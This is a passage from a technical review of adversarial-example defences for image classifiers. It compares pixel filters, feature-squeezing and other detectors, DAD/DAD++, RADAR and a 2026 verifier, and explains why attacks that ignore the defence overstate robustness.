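Xu and colleagues tested two adversarially trained models on all 10,000 MNIST test images. One was trained on examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step as large as the whole budget. The other was the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues. Both were trained with an L∞ budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Xu and colleagues compared each model, with and without the filter, to an ordinary model with the filter. They left out their detector, so every image received a label.

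Against FGSM at a budget of 0.3, the ordinary model with the filter scored 93.03%, and the FGSM-trained model without it scored 92.38%. The filter gave a slightly higher score than training on this same attack, though it is a preprocessing step that adds almost no computation. At budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, however, the PGD-trained model without the filter outscored the ordinary model with it.

Against PGD at a budget of 0.4, the filter alone gave 87.60%, adversarial training alone gave 14.84%, and both together gave 94.21%, 6.61 percentage points more than the filter alone. Adversarial training did poorly by itself because the budget was a third larger than any used in training. The filter brought the images back inside the training range.

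The filter turns pixels below 0.5 black and the rest white. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4, a nearly black pixel at 0.05 can rise only to 0.45, so it still comes out black. A grey pixel at 0.45 needs a rise of only 0.05 to come out white. An attacker who knows this will concentrate on grey pixels near the cutoff, but a scanned digit has few of them. Even if the attacker fades the ink of a pure black-and-white digit to 0.6 and raises the background to 0.4, the filter restores the digit exactly.

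*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) confirms that MNIST pixel values cluster near 0 and 1, and that turning them black or white hardly affects a model's accuracy. A simple model with such a filter resists changes of up to about 0.5 per pixel, but the filter also makes some images that people read as different digits identical, so the model confidently gives them the same label. A model can therefore achieve higher robust accuracy at very large perturbation budgets by ignoring changes that matter to a person.

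The distribution of pixel values also affects adversarial training. When the training and test digits are already black and white, an adversarially trained model has almost the same accuracy under attack as on clean images, according to *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019). Much of the robustness that adversarial training achieves on MNIST therefore seems to come from the dataset.

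Colour photographs have no such gap in the middle of the scale. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with single-pixel images, where one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. The one-bit filter turns both white and erases the difference between them. Adding more levels can keep the classes apart, but it also puts the cutoffs closer together, so a smaller change can move a pixel across one.

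Four bits per colour give 16 levels, 17/255 apart, with a cutoff halfway between neighbouring levels. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attacker can push a colour value across a cutoff unless it sits exactly on a level, as 16 of the 256 possible values do. With five bits, the attacker can push any value across a cutoff. Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the levels to suit the dataset, but the method still failed on complex images.

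They also tested the original colour-depth filter against an attacker who knew about it. The filter still substantially improved both ordinary and adversarially trained models on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, traffic signs or ImageNet. It therefore probably does help an adversarially trained digit classifier, although the static test could not have shown this, and there is little reason to expect the same benefit on photographs.

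The 6.61-point gain in the static test is also hard to interpret. Because the attack ignored the filter, the ordinary model and the adversarially trained model were presumably tested on different adversarial images, each fitted to the model behind the filter. The result may have risen from 87.60% to 94.21% because the adversarially trained model was better at resisting flipped pixels, or because the attack on it happened to flip fewer pixels.

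### Joint detectors on ordinary models

The detector built on feature squeezing was tested separately, without adversarial training. *Adversarial Example Defenses* recounts that an early version correctly labelled 99.74% of a balanced set of clean images and adversarial images made with FGSM and JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a lot. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reported accuracies of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 against the attacks of Carlini and Wagner (CW), which search for a very small change that produces the wrong label.

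The most extensive test, by Xu and colleagues, covered eleven attacks. They ran each attack on 100 correctly classified images per dataset, used half of the results to set up the detector and tested it on the rest. Four of the attacks aim for a particular wrong label, and they ran each of these twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that the joint detectors caught. Where there are two figures, they are for these two targets.

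| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM, an iterated FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool, which steps just past the nearest class boundary | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW, L∞ version | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| CW, L2 version | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| CW, L0 version | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
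| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
| All attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |

The bottom row is an average over attacks, and six of the eleven on CIFAR-10 are versions of CW. A real attacker would pick the method that works best. FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 85% of the images, and the detector missed about four fifths of those, so roughly two thirds of the images were misclassified without being detected. FGSM is the oldest attack in the set and needs the least computation, and it used a perturbation budget of about 4/255, half the usual one. Each figure is based on only about 50 images, but the gap between FGSM and CW is far too wide to be due to chance.

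Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM evade detection because they make larger changes than the newer attacks, while squeezing is better suited to small ones. That fits the CIFAR-10 results for FGSM but not for BIM. BIM changed the CIFAR-10 images by an average Euclidean distance of 0.37, compared with 0.45 to 0.53 for the L∞ version of CW, and its largest change to any pixel was also smaller. The detector still caught only 55% of the BIM examples, against at least 98% of the CW ones. A likelier explanation is that CW keeps the perturbation so small that a little smoothing can undo its effect, whereas BIM keeps raising the model's loss until it runs out of steps.

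Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested a similar idea on the same models and thresholds, using 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attacks ignored the detector. Sharma and Chen only raised CW's confidence margin, which is how far the wrong class must lead the others in the model's raw scores before the attack counts as finished. They also ran EAD, a relative of CW that penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as the Euclidean distance.

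On CIFAR-10, with a margin of 10 as in the original experiments, targeted CW attacks never got past the detector, which agrees with the 100% detection that Xu and colleagues reported. When Sharma and Chen ran untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label, CW succeeded on 32% of images and EAD on 46%. The successful examples had average L2 distances from the originals of 0.27 and 0.38 respectively, within the usual budget of 0.5. Xu and colleagues had run only targeted CW attacks, so their table does not show this weakness.

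Raising the margin to 30 brought both untargeted attacks to 78%, and a margin of 70 brought them to 100%. These examples exceed the usual budget, with an average distance for CW of 0.71 at a margin of 30 and 2.83 at 70. Sharma and Chen argue that the distortion still looks slight. The detector was more robust on MNIST, where CW needed a margin of 40 to reach 87% and changed some pixels by an average of 0.83 at that margin.

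Detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The headline detection rates come with false positive rates of 4% to 8%. Xu and colleagues adjusted their detector's thresholds for a comparison with MagNet, so that it wrongly flagged only 0.40% of ordinary MNIST images and 1.28% of CIFAR-10 images. The share of successful attacks it caught fell from 98.15% to 78.75% on MNIST, and from 84.53% to 61.88% on CIFAR-10. Settings closer to these would suit a busy service that handles mostly legitimate traffic.

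### Detectors on adversarially trained models

Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert (2019), in *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, measured how adversarial training affects a detector. They compared feature squeezing with their own detector on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

Their detector also distorts the image and runs the model on each distorted copy. It joins the resulting class probabilities into one long vector, the image's signature γ(*x*). It then compares this with μ_*j*, the average signature of all training images in class *j*, where *j* is the label the model gives to the undistorted image. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

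$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{\gamma(x)^{\top} \mu_j}{\|\gamma(x)\|_2 \, \|\mu_j\|_2}$$

An ordinary image of a stop sign should react to blurring much as other stop signs do and score close to 1. An image that is classified as a stop sign only because of a perturbation should score lower. Computing the averages requires the whole labelled training set, so this detector is not data-free.

For adversarial training, Cennamo and colleagues trained their finished classifiers for a few more epochs, replacing half of each batch with FGSM examples at a budget of 0.04. They then recomputed every attack against the resulting models, so the attacks took account of the adversarial training but ignored the detector.

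The table below reports detection as AUC, the chance that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a random adversarial image than to a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. Each cell shows the AUC before and after adversarial training.

| Dataset and attack | Model's accuracy under attack | AUC, feature squeezing | AUC, their own detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CW | 13.32 → 14.18% | 82.34 → 81.40% | 96.58 → 96.65% |
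| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 13.97 → 14.29% | 82.21 → 80.73% | 97.00 → 96.73% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.01 | 21.08 → 46.65% | 88.89 → 79.81% | 84.17 → 86.48% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.04 | 12.66 → 28.16% | 74.90 → 72.50% | 67.52 → 78.41% |
| GTSRB, CW | 3.66 → 4.31% | 96.55 → 88.39% | 99.77 → 93.26% |
| GTSRB, DeepFool | 3.52 → 4.22% | 96.16 → 88.61% | 99.62 → 93.26% |
| GTSRB, FGSM at 0.01 | 42.19 → 73.49% | 93.74 → 92.20% | 92.54 → 95.77% |
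| GTSRB, FGSM at 0.04 | 20.58 → 31.80% | 73.60 → 89.45% | 74.08 → 92.81% |

Cennamo and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps detection, especially against FGSM. It raised their own detector's AUC in five of the eight rows, though one of those gains was only 0.07 points. It raised feature squeezing's AUC in only one row and lowered it in the other seven, by as much as nine points. AUC measures how well a detector separates adversarial from ordinary images across all possible thresholds, so choosing a new threshold for the adversarially trained model would not recover the loss.

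The largest drops against CW and DeepFool occurred on traffic signs. Cennamo and colleagues attribute the poorer results against these attacks to the slightly lower accuracy of the retrained models. But the GTSRB model lost only 0.93 points of clean accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 model lost 3.25 and its detection scores against CW hardly changed, so there must be another cause. Perhaps the retrained model's outputs change less when an adversarial traffic sign is smoothed, which would give both detectors a smaller difference to measure.

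The adversarial training was also not very strong. It used a single-step attack for a few epochs, and the CIFAR-10 model still labelled only 14.18% of images correctly under the CW attack. The study therefore does not establish how well feature squeezing would work on a thoroughly trained robust model. It also does not report the accuracy of the model and detector as one system, so it gives no value for the combined effect Δ. Still, it shows that the two defences can interfere with each other even when the attacker ignores one of them.

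In the same study, adding squeezers made feature squeezing worse at detecting CW on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Its AUC fell from 87.96% with reduced colour depth alone to 82.34% with a median filter added and 75.63% with conversion to greyscale added as well. The likely cause is that feature squeezing takes the largest of several scores, which produces more false alarms. The detector based on class averages, which takes no maximum, improved slightly with each addition. Xu and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that their joint detector matched or beat the best single squeezer against every attack, but they chose it after trying several combinations.

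### DAD and DAD++: detection followed by correction

A system that rejects suspicious images gives its user no answer for those images. In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) instead tried to repair the flagged images, without access to the model's training data. DAD combines a detector with an add-on that filters the input.

To build the detector, the defender trains a classifier on an unrelated dataset, attacks it with PGD, and trains a small network to tell clean images from adversarial ones using the classifier's raw class scores. The defender then attaches this detector to the model that needs protection and adapts the detector using unlabelled test images, some clean and some adversarial. The adaptation rewards confident predictions and pushes the average prediction towards an even split between "clean" and "adversarial". It also groups similar images and trains the detector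 on the labels of those groups.

This counts as data-free, but it needs a batch of traffic that already contains attacks. The push towards an even split could also cause problems in ordinary use, where perhaps one image in thousands is adversarial. The tests never came near such a ratio. *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, tried two clean images for every adversarial one. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the detector then wrongly flagged 23% of the clean images in the AutoAttack test.

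The correction step filters the image because many attacks put their perturbation in its fine detail. A Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and the filter keeps only those below a cutoff frequency, called the radius. A smaller radius removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image.

DAD chooses the radius separately for each image. It starts at 2 and goes up in steps of 2, computing two numbers between 0 and 1 at each step. The first is the visual similarity between the filtered image and the received one. The second is the share of ten runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, in which the model gives the filtered image the same label as the received image. If the received image is adversarial, its label is wrong, and a filtered copy that keeps this label probably still contains the perturbation. DAD therefore uses the largest radius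 reached before the share equals or exceeds the similarity. For example, if the similarity is 0.7 at radius 10 and five of the ten runs keep the label, but at radius 12 the similarity is 0.8 and nine runs keep it, DAD filters at radius 10.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, DAD raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.07% to 93.05%. The detector flagged 91.42% of the adversarial images and 0.04% of the clean ones. Most of the remaining failures came from the correction step, since even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy under attack to only 40.25%.

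When the detector mistakes a clean image for an adversarial one, correction tends to spoil a label that was right, because the method looks for a radius at which the label becomes unstable. DAD++ reduces this damage by filtering every image and using the detector's confidence to set a minimum radius. For an image 32 pixels wide, the minimum is 32 times the probability that the image is clean. An image rated 90% likely to be clean gets a radius of about 28 and passes almost unchanged, while at 10% the minimum is about 3. In the PGD test on CUB, DAD lowered clean accuracy from 75.33% to 63.05%, while DAD++ lowered it only to 70.97%. Accuracy under attack was 30.60% with DAD and 28.93% with DAD++.

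Neither paper tested attacks designed to account for the detector or the filter. Nayak and colleagues ran PGD, an iterated FGSM and AutoAttack against the classifier alone, then passed the resulting images to the defence. The DAD++ tests that mix adversarial images from several attacks, in which CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 30% and 35%, have the same limitation. They show that a detector first trained on PGD examples also recognises those from AutoAttack, but not how well it works when an attacker puts the perturbation into the coarse patterns that the filter keeps.

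These papers include adversarial training only as a method to compare against. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Nayak and colleagues report 48.51% under PGD for DAD++ and 46.07% for an adversarially trained model. The comparison is uneven because PGD attacks the entire defence in the adversarially trained model, but only the bare classifier in DAD++, ignoring everything that DAD++ adds.

Without DAD++, none of the base models it protected scored above 3.4% under attack. An adversarially trained model, by contrast, still labels many attacked images correctly. If the detector in DAD or DAD++ flags one of these images, the correction step may replace the correct label with a wrong one. These experiments could not reveal this problem on models that start at 0%, because those models have no correct labels to lose.

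### All three kinds of defence together

Each pair of defences has had at least one static test, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Adversarial training | Add-on | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, one-bit filter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xu and colleagues, joint detectors | No | No | Yes |
| Cennamo and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| DAD and DAD++ | No | Yes | Yes |

No experiment here combines post-training defences, detection and adversarial training, though one may exist elsewhere. For now, the case for using all three has to rest on evidence about pairs, which is mixed. The filter helped adversarial training on black-and-white digits, but adversarial training mostly weakened the feature-squeezing detector on colour images. DAD's correction step could undo some of what adversarial training achieves. A combination of all three might have any of these effects.

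### What static attacks can and cannot show

A static attack can show that a defence fails. If images made without accounting for the detector get past it, as the FGSM examples did on CIFAR-10, an attacker who knows about the detector can do at least as well by submitting the same images. Static tests also represent a real threat, since some attackers do not know what defences the model has, or reuse adversarial examples made for another purpose. The 84.53% and 37.37% figures are relevant to a defender who worries mainly about such attackers, though Sharma and Chen showed that changing a single attack setting can change such figures considerably.

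Attacks that ignore the added defence cannot show that a stack of defences is stronger than its best part. In such a static test, the attacker searches only for images that fool the base model. Many of those images lie close to a class boundary, and almost any later change, such as rounding, blurring or removing fine detail, may push some of them back across it. The defended system then scores higher, even if the attacker could have found other images within the same budget that survive the change. The base model's own score does not benefit in this way, because the attack was designed for that model.

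Attacks that ignore the added defence can produce implausibly good results. In the comparison by Nayak and colleagues, DIDIP, which rebuilds each image with a newly fitted network, raises an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 83.1%. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack. An evaluator would have to attack the filter and the classifier together before concluding that adding a filter to an ordinary model works better than adversarial training.

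## Tests with attacks aimed at every detector in the stack

Several groups have built attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, almost always against ordinary classifiers. In the older tests, they ran each attack until it succeeded, with no fixed perturbation budget, and reported the average L2 distance between the adversarial images and the originals. A larger distance means a stronger defence.

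### The dispute over feature squeezing

A group at Berkeley attacked feature squeezing in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, with full knowledge of the squeezers and the detector's threshold. They drew 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, dropped those the classifier already misclassified, and evaded the combined detector on every remaining image. They also attacked each squeezer on its own as a filter. The colour-depth filter reduced MNIST images to one bit and CIFAR-10 images to three.

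| Defence | Average L2 distance, MNIST | Average L2 distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Lower colour depth, as a filter | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both squeezers, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, beating the detector took 23.3% more distortion than beating the colour-depth filter alone, but on CIFAR-10 it took over a third less. The CIFAR-10 result is odd because an image that the detector accepts gets nearly the same probabilities before and after squeezing. If the model mislabels such an image, it also mislabels the version with fewer colours, or nearly does. Beating the detector should therefore take about as much distortion as beating the filter, or more. The filter's CIFAR-10 figure is probably too high because the attack searched poorly. Rounding removes the gradient, so the attack had to rely on random restarts to find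 images that still fooled the model after rounding. All the distances in the table are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so the 23.3% gain on MNIST is uncertain too.

The detector still made attacks harder, roughly tripling the distance they had to move an image on both datasets compared with no defence. On CIFAR-10, the average was slightly above the customary L2 budget of 0.5. The MNIST distance of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white.

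Xu and colleagues obtained the attack code and ran it on a better MNIST classifier with a newer version of their detector. They had lowered the threshold from 0.3076 to 0.0029, so an image passes only if squeezing moves less than about 0.15% of the probability between classes, compared with about 15% before. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 68% of images. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when they aimed for the next class in the list and 24% when they aimed for the least likely class.

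Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced unrecognisable or suspicious images. In the successful untargeted examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79. When they clipped all changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, untargeted success fell to 1% and targeted success to zero.

Randomizing the one-bit filter's cutoff reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks without clipping from 68% to 17%. An attack aimed at three cutoffs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, but with larger changes to the images.

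These figures support the detector less than they seem to. With no limit on the change, an attacker can always succeed by submitting a genuine picture of another digit, which the detector accepts about 96% of the time. Success rates of 68% or 17% therefore measure how well the attack's search worked, and it seems to have worked badly. Against the random cutoffs, the attack on three cutoffs reached the least likely class on 28.5% of images, slightly more than the 24% that the original attack reached against a fixed cutoff, even though the fixed cutoff should have been easier to beat.

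The 1% figure is only a lower bound on the success rate of the best attack with a budget of 0.3, and the true rate may be much higher. The attack behind the figure minimises Euclidean distance, so it tends to make large changes to relatively few pixels. Clipping a finished image to the budget removes more than half of an average-sized peak change and adds nothing elsewhere to compensate. An attacker with that budget would search within it from the start, as PGD does.

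The share may still be small. Changes of up to 0.3 rarely push a scanned digit's pixels across the one-bit cutoff, so the squeezed copy usually keeps its correct label, which exposes the attack. Chen and colleagues tested the colour-depth filter on MNIST and found that it helped even against informed attackers, which also suggests a small share.

The reply covers only MNIST. Xu and colleagues did not test their detectors for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because they had no version of the non-local smoothing filter that the attack could use. Those detectors also can't use a strict threshold, because squeezing changes the model's output considerably even for ordinary photographs.

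Sharma and Chen supplied the missing evidence for CIFAR-10 in 2018, although they did not aim their attacks at the detector. Besides the CW and EAD attacks described earlier, they ran an iterated FGSM, which beat the CIFAR-10 detector on all 100 images with a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255, a little over twice the usual 8/255). Some attacks succeeded with much smaller changes. The untargeted CW attack that succeeded on 32% of images changed the most affected pixel by 0.033 on average, which is close to 8/255. An attacker who also targeted the detector could do at least as well.

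On MNIST, their results are more favourable to Xu and colleagues. In every setting where an attack got past the MNIST detector, the largest pixel change averaged more than 0.66, and the iterated FGSM needed changes of 0.9 to reach 100% success, which left clearly visible distortion. So the detector may well withstand attacks on handwritten digits within the 0.3 budget, but it fails on small colour photographs, even against attackers who don't know it is there.

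### Three unrelated detectors on one classifier

Xu and colleagues chose their squeezers to complement one another. A user who stacks defences from different sources is more likely to end up with parts that nobody designed to work together. *Adversarial Example Defenses* also covers this case, with three detectors attached to the same CIFAR-10 classifier:

- an image detector, which is a separate network trained to tell original images from adversarial ones;
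- a layer detector, designed by Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, which is a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers;
- a density detector, which applies the kernel density method described earlier to the classifier's last hidden layer, class by class.

The stack rejects an image if any of its three detectors flags it. Adversarial images were an average L2 distance of 0.11 from the originals without detectors and 0.18 with all three. This is an increase of about 60%, but the usual limit of 0.5 still allows an attacker nearly three times the distance that the average image requires.

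To find out why the stack added so little, the group made adversarial images against one detector at a time and checked how many also passed the others.

| Attack aimed at | Passes image detector | Passes layer detector | Passes density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector contributes almost nothing. At least 92% of the images made to fool one of the other detectors also pass it, without the attacker targeting it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found the reason when they tested the same detector on its own in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image looked more typical of its class than the original did in 80% of cases.

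The image detector and the layer detector each catch about half of the adversarial images that fool the other. Carlini and Wagner give rough baselines for attacks that ignore both detectors. The best layer detector they could train missed 19% of these images, and the image detector missed 30%. In the transfer table, aiming at the image detector raises the share that passes the layer detector to 43%, and aiming at the layer detector raises the share that passes the image detector to 51%. The comparison is approximate, because the two studies trained their detectors separately and may have used different thresholds. Still, it suggests that the detectors share a weakness, and that attacking one considerably improves an attacker's chances against the other.

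Shared weaknesses only partly explain the attack's success. If an attacker relied on transfer alone, the stack would stop roughly half of the images made against its image or layer detector. The attack on the whole stack did not depend on transfer, because it searched for images that fooled the classifier and all three detectors together, and these images were only slightly further from the originals.

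Rejecting an image when any detector flags it also increases false alarms. Three detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images would together flag about 14% if their errors were independent. On CIFAR-10, detectors in this stack had false positive rates of 28% and 40% at Carlini and Wagner's 19% and 30% miss rates, so a stack at those settings would reject at least 40% of legitimate images.

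*Adversarial Example Defenses* also tests an ensemble of 21 MNIST classifiers. One classifies all ten digits, and each of the others specialises in a subset. The designers hoped that an attacker could not fool all of them in the same way, so disagreement would reveal an attack. For every image, the Berkeley group got the general classifier and all the relevant specialists to agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, at an average distance of 2.50. They report that this is 81.2% more than an attack on a single classifier needs, but the single-classifier figure of 1.38 apparently comes from untargeted attacks, which are easier. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks on a single MNIST classifier needed 2.05, and the ensemble adds about 22% to that.

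### Ten detectors, and the difficulty of attacking them well

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Even against attackers who did not know about the detector, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed. Against attackers with full knowledge of the detector, five methods added no robustness and three added a little. The other two clearly increased the distortion an attack needed, but only on simple datasets.

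Blurring images by averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the correct label for 80% of adversarial images made without accounting for the blur. But when the attacker treated the blur as the first layer of the network, the attack needed no larger changes to the images than it did without the defence.

Another method used principal component analysis to look for unusual patterns and seemed to work on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to pixels at the edges of the images, which are almost always zero in real digits but which the attacks had changed slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the method found no difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

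The strongest method in Carlini and Wagner's test runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it increased the average distance an attack had to move an image about fivefold, to 1.1. Carlini and Wagner noted that such changes are still imperceptible, but they considered this the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken. By the customary budget of 0.5, an average of 1.1 would count as a substantial defence, although later attacks might reduce it. Randomness also forced the attacker to make larger changes in Xu and colleagues' experiment with random cutoffs.

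This detector also shows how easily an adaptive test can mislead. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the same approach that had beaten other detectors, and it still caught 60% of the adversarial images. That result alone would have made the defence look fairly robust. They then worked out why the search was failing and changed what it optimised, after which 98% of attacks succeeded.

Keeping the detector secret helps little. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the layer detector on different halves of the data and gave the attacker access to the classifier and only one of the copies. Of the images made to fool that copy, 84% also passed the hidden one. This rose to 98% when the attacker accepted 28% more distortion.

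Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why tests often overstate how well detectors work. Evaluators usually combine the attack's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, in a weighted sum. Such an attack can use up its budget making an image look extremely harmless to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly. The attack then fails, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Evaluators don't know the right weight beforehand, and it may have to change during a single attack.

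Bryniarski and colleagues designed attacks that avoid spending effort on a goal the image already meets. They tested them on four detectors that had been published at major conferences and not yet broken. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all four protected classifiers to 0%, and every detector did worse than guessing at telling adversarial images from ordinary ones. One of the detectors plants hidden weak spots in the classifier as bait and watches for attacks that use them. Its designers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers at a budget of 0.01, but Bryniarski and colleagues reached 100% at the same budget, with the detector's false positive rate at 5%.

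Tramèr and colleagues also succeeded with attacks that made an adversarial image produce nearly the same activations, at some layer inside the classifier, as a real image of a different class. A detector that uses activations from that layer or later ones then has little information for telling the two images apart. Adding more such detectors does not help much, because they all receive the same misleading activations.

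### Adversarial training for the detector

If a detector fails because its training included no attacks aimed at it, an obvious remedy is to add them. Metzen and colleagues tried this in 2017. They froze a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained their layer detector on images generated anew for every batch to attack both the classifier and the current detector. The balance between fooling the classifier and evading the detector varied at random.

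The test images were an even mix of ordinary images and successful adversarial ones, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector trained on a fixed set of attacks fell almost to that level when the attacker took it into account. The hardened detector stayed above 70% whatever the attacker's priorities were. That is progress, but a detector that catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of ordinary images would score 70%. The attacker was also limited to changing each colour value by one step out of 255, an eighth of the usual limit.

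Carlini and Wagner re-trained the layer detector on a fixed set of adversarial images and found that the detector raised the distance an attacker needs from 0.169 to 0.227. They did not attack the hardened version, so their test does not show whether the hardening works.

Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen defences, including Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a later method that trains a detector for each class against attacks on that detector. They cite the method as a case where the attack used in training was too weak.

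*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) returned to the idea with stronger attacks. Its method, RADAR, leaves the classifier unchanged and hardens a separate, full-sized network that examines the image. The detectors initially recognised ordinary PGD examples almost perfectly, but against attacks aimed at the classifier and the detector together, most had an AUC of zero, meaning they rated practically every adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean ones. Lapid and colleagues then trained the detectors further on images from one of Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks.

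At a false positive rate of 5%, the average share of successful attacks fell from about 84% to between 1% and 2% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes of ImageNet, it fell from about 98% to almost zero. The detectors also worked for classifiers they had not been trained with.

There is good reason to doubt these numbers. Lapid and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, but their attacks generally succeeded more often at smaller budgets, at rates of up to 17%. Every image within a smaller budget also lies within a larger one, so the best attack at 16/255 must succeed at least as often as the best attack at any smaller budget. The attacks at 16/255 evidently missed adversarial images that existed within that budget.

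The attack's large steps may be partly to blame. Each step could move a pixel by nearly half the budget, whereas Metzen and colleagues had found small steps essential for fooling a classifier and a detector together. Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attack stops making progress after a few steps once the detector has been hardened. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the search got stuck. The test attacks were the one used in training, a close variant of it, and plain PGD, so they were unlikely to reveal a weakness that the training had missed.

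Lapid and colleagues compared RADAR with other detectors at 8/255 and report that it reached a robust accuracy of 99.8%, about 26 points above the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. This gap is surprising because Tramèr proved that detection is nearly as hard as classification. No independent group appears to have re-tested RADAR.

### A hardened verifier in 2026

A similar design produced far more modest results in November 2026. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, called a verifier, beside it. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to correctly label images that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's label. Each class has its own threshold, set using ordinary images, and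 the system wrongly rejects between 5.1% and 5.6% of ordinary test images.

The table shows the share of adversarial images that fooled the classifier and got past the verifier when the attacker knew about both. STL-10 is another photo dataset with ten classes.

| Dataset | PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | CW-style attack, L2 budget 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.23% | 95.63% |
| SVHN | 56.90% | 94.53% |
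| STL-10 | 51.30% | 37.60% |

Two other L∞ attacks, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training, gave almost the same results as PGD. The alarming L2 figures come from attacks with a budget of 3.0, six times the customary one for CIFAR-10. The verifier probably does better on STL-10 because the images are larger, so the same L2 distance means a smaller change to each pixel.

In one CIFAR-10 run, the adversarial training reduced the share of attacks that got through from 99.80% to 53.80%. Four detectors without such training let through between 97% and 100% of the attacks aimed at them. Another part of the method, which makes the training attacks imitate the classifier's usual activation patterns, improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made it worse at detection. Without that part, 51.07% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got through.

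The complete system's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is roughly 40%, since the classifier labels 92.98% of clean images correctly and the attack defeats the system on about 57% of those. False alarms lower this figure further. It would also be lower if the attacker could settle for any wrong label, because these attacks each aimed for a particular one. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 adversarially trained model reaches 44.04% by itself at the same budget.

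The verifier is effectively an adversarially trained classifier, with a clean accuracy of 85.70% on CIFAR-10. Using it as a detector lets the system keep the ordinary classifier's more accurate labels on clean images, but the system rejects about one in twenty of those images. That could be worthwhile for some users, but it is a different benefit from greater robustness.

### Detectors on adversarially trained classifiers

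All of these attacks targeted detectors paired with ordinary classifiers. Lapid and colleagues write that tailored attacks can fool detectors even when the classifier has undergone adversarial training, and cite Carlini and Wagner among others, but that study used ordinary classifiers. The most recent test, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, is also not an adaptive test of a detector on a thoroughly trained robust classifier. Such a test may exist, but it has not become standard evidence.

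It is possible to work out how good such a detector would have to be. Let *c* be the classifier's accuracy on clean images, *a* its robust accuracy without the detector and *p* the false positive rate. Let *d* be the share of the images an attacker could otherwise exploit on which the detector stops every attack. If false alarms are spread evenly, the robust accuracy of the stack is

$$\mathrm{RA}(S) = (1-p)\,\bigl(a + d\,(c-a)\bigr)$$

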